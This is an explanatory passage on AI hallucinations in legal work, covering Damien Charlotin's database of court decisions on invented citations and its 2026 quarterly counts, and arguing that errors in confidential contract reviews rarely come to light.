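Most publicly recorded legal hallucinations are invented citations in court filings. Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps a database of decisions about them. It had 2,334 cases by November 23, 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). The count fell from 462 in the first quarter of the year to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better models and tools.

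Some of the decline may reflect delays in finding cases. The database had about 712 decisions on December 29, 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). It has since grown by about 1,620, but the quarterly figures for 2026 add up to only 1,390. Charlotin must therefore have added roughly 230 older cases, and the counts for the latest quarters may grow in the same way.

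Opponents find errors in court filings because they have a reason to look and can check citations in public sources. According to a June 2026 article on Mondaq, the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell apologized to a New York judge in April 2026 after opposing lawyers found inaccuracies in its filing. The article also notes that Charlotin includes a case only if a court or tribunal has found or implied that a party relied on hallucinated material.

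A contract review rarely meets those conditions. The contracts and the lawyers' memo are confidential, and the other side never sees the memo. A missed change-of-control clause may do no harm until a customer uses it, perhaps years after the sale, and an invented liability cap may go unnoticed until there is a loss. The client and the law firm may then settle privately. If the dispute reaches court, the judge will probably rule on what the contract means without needing to know whether a person or a model misread it.
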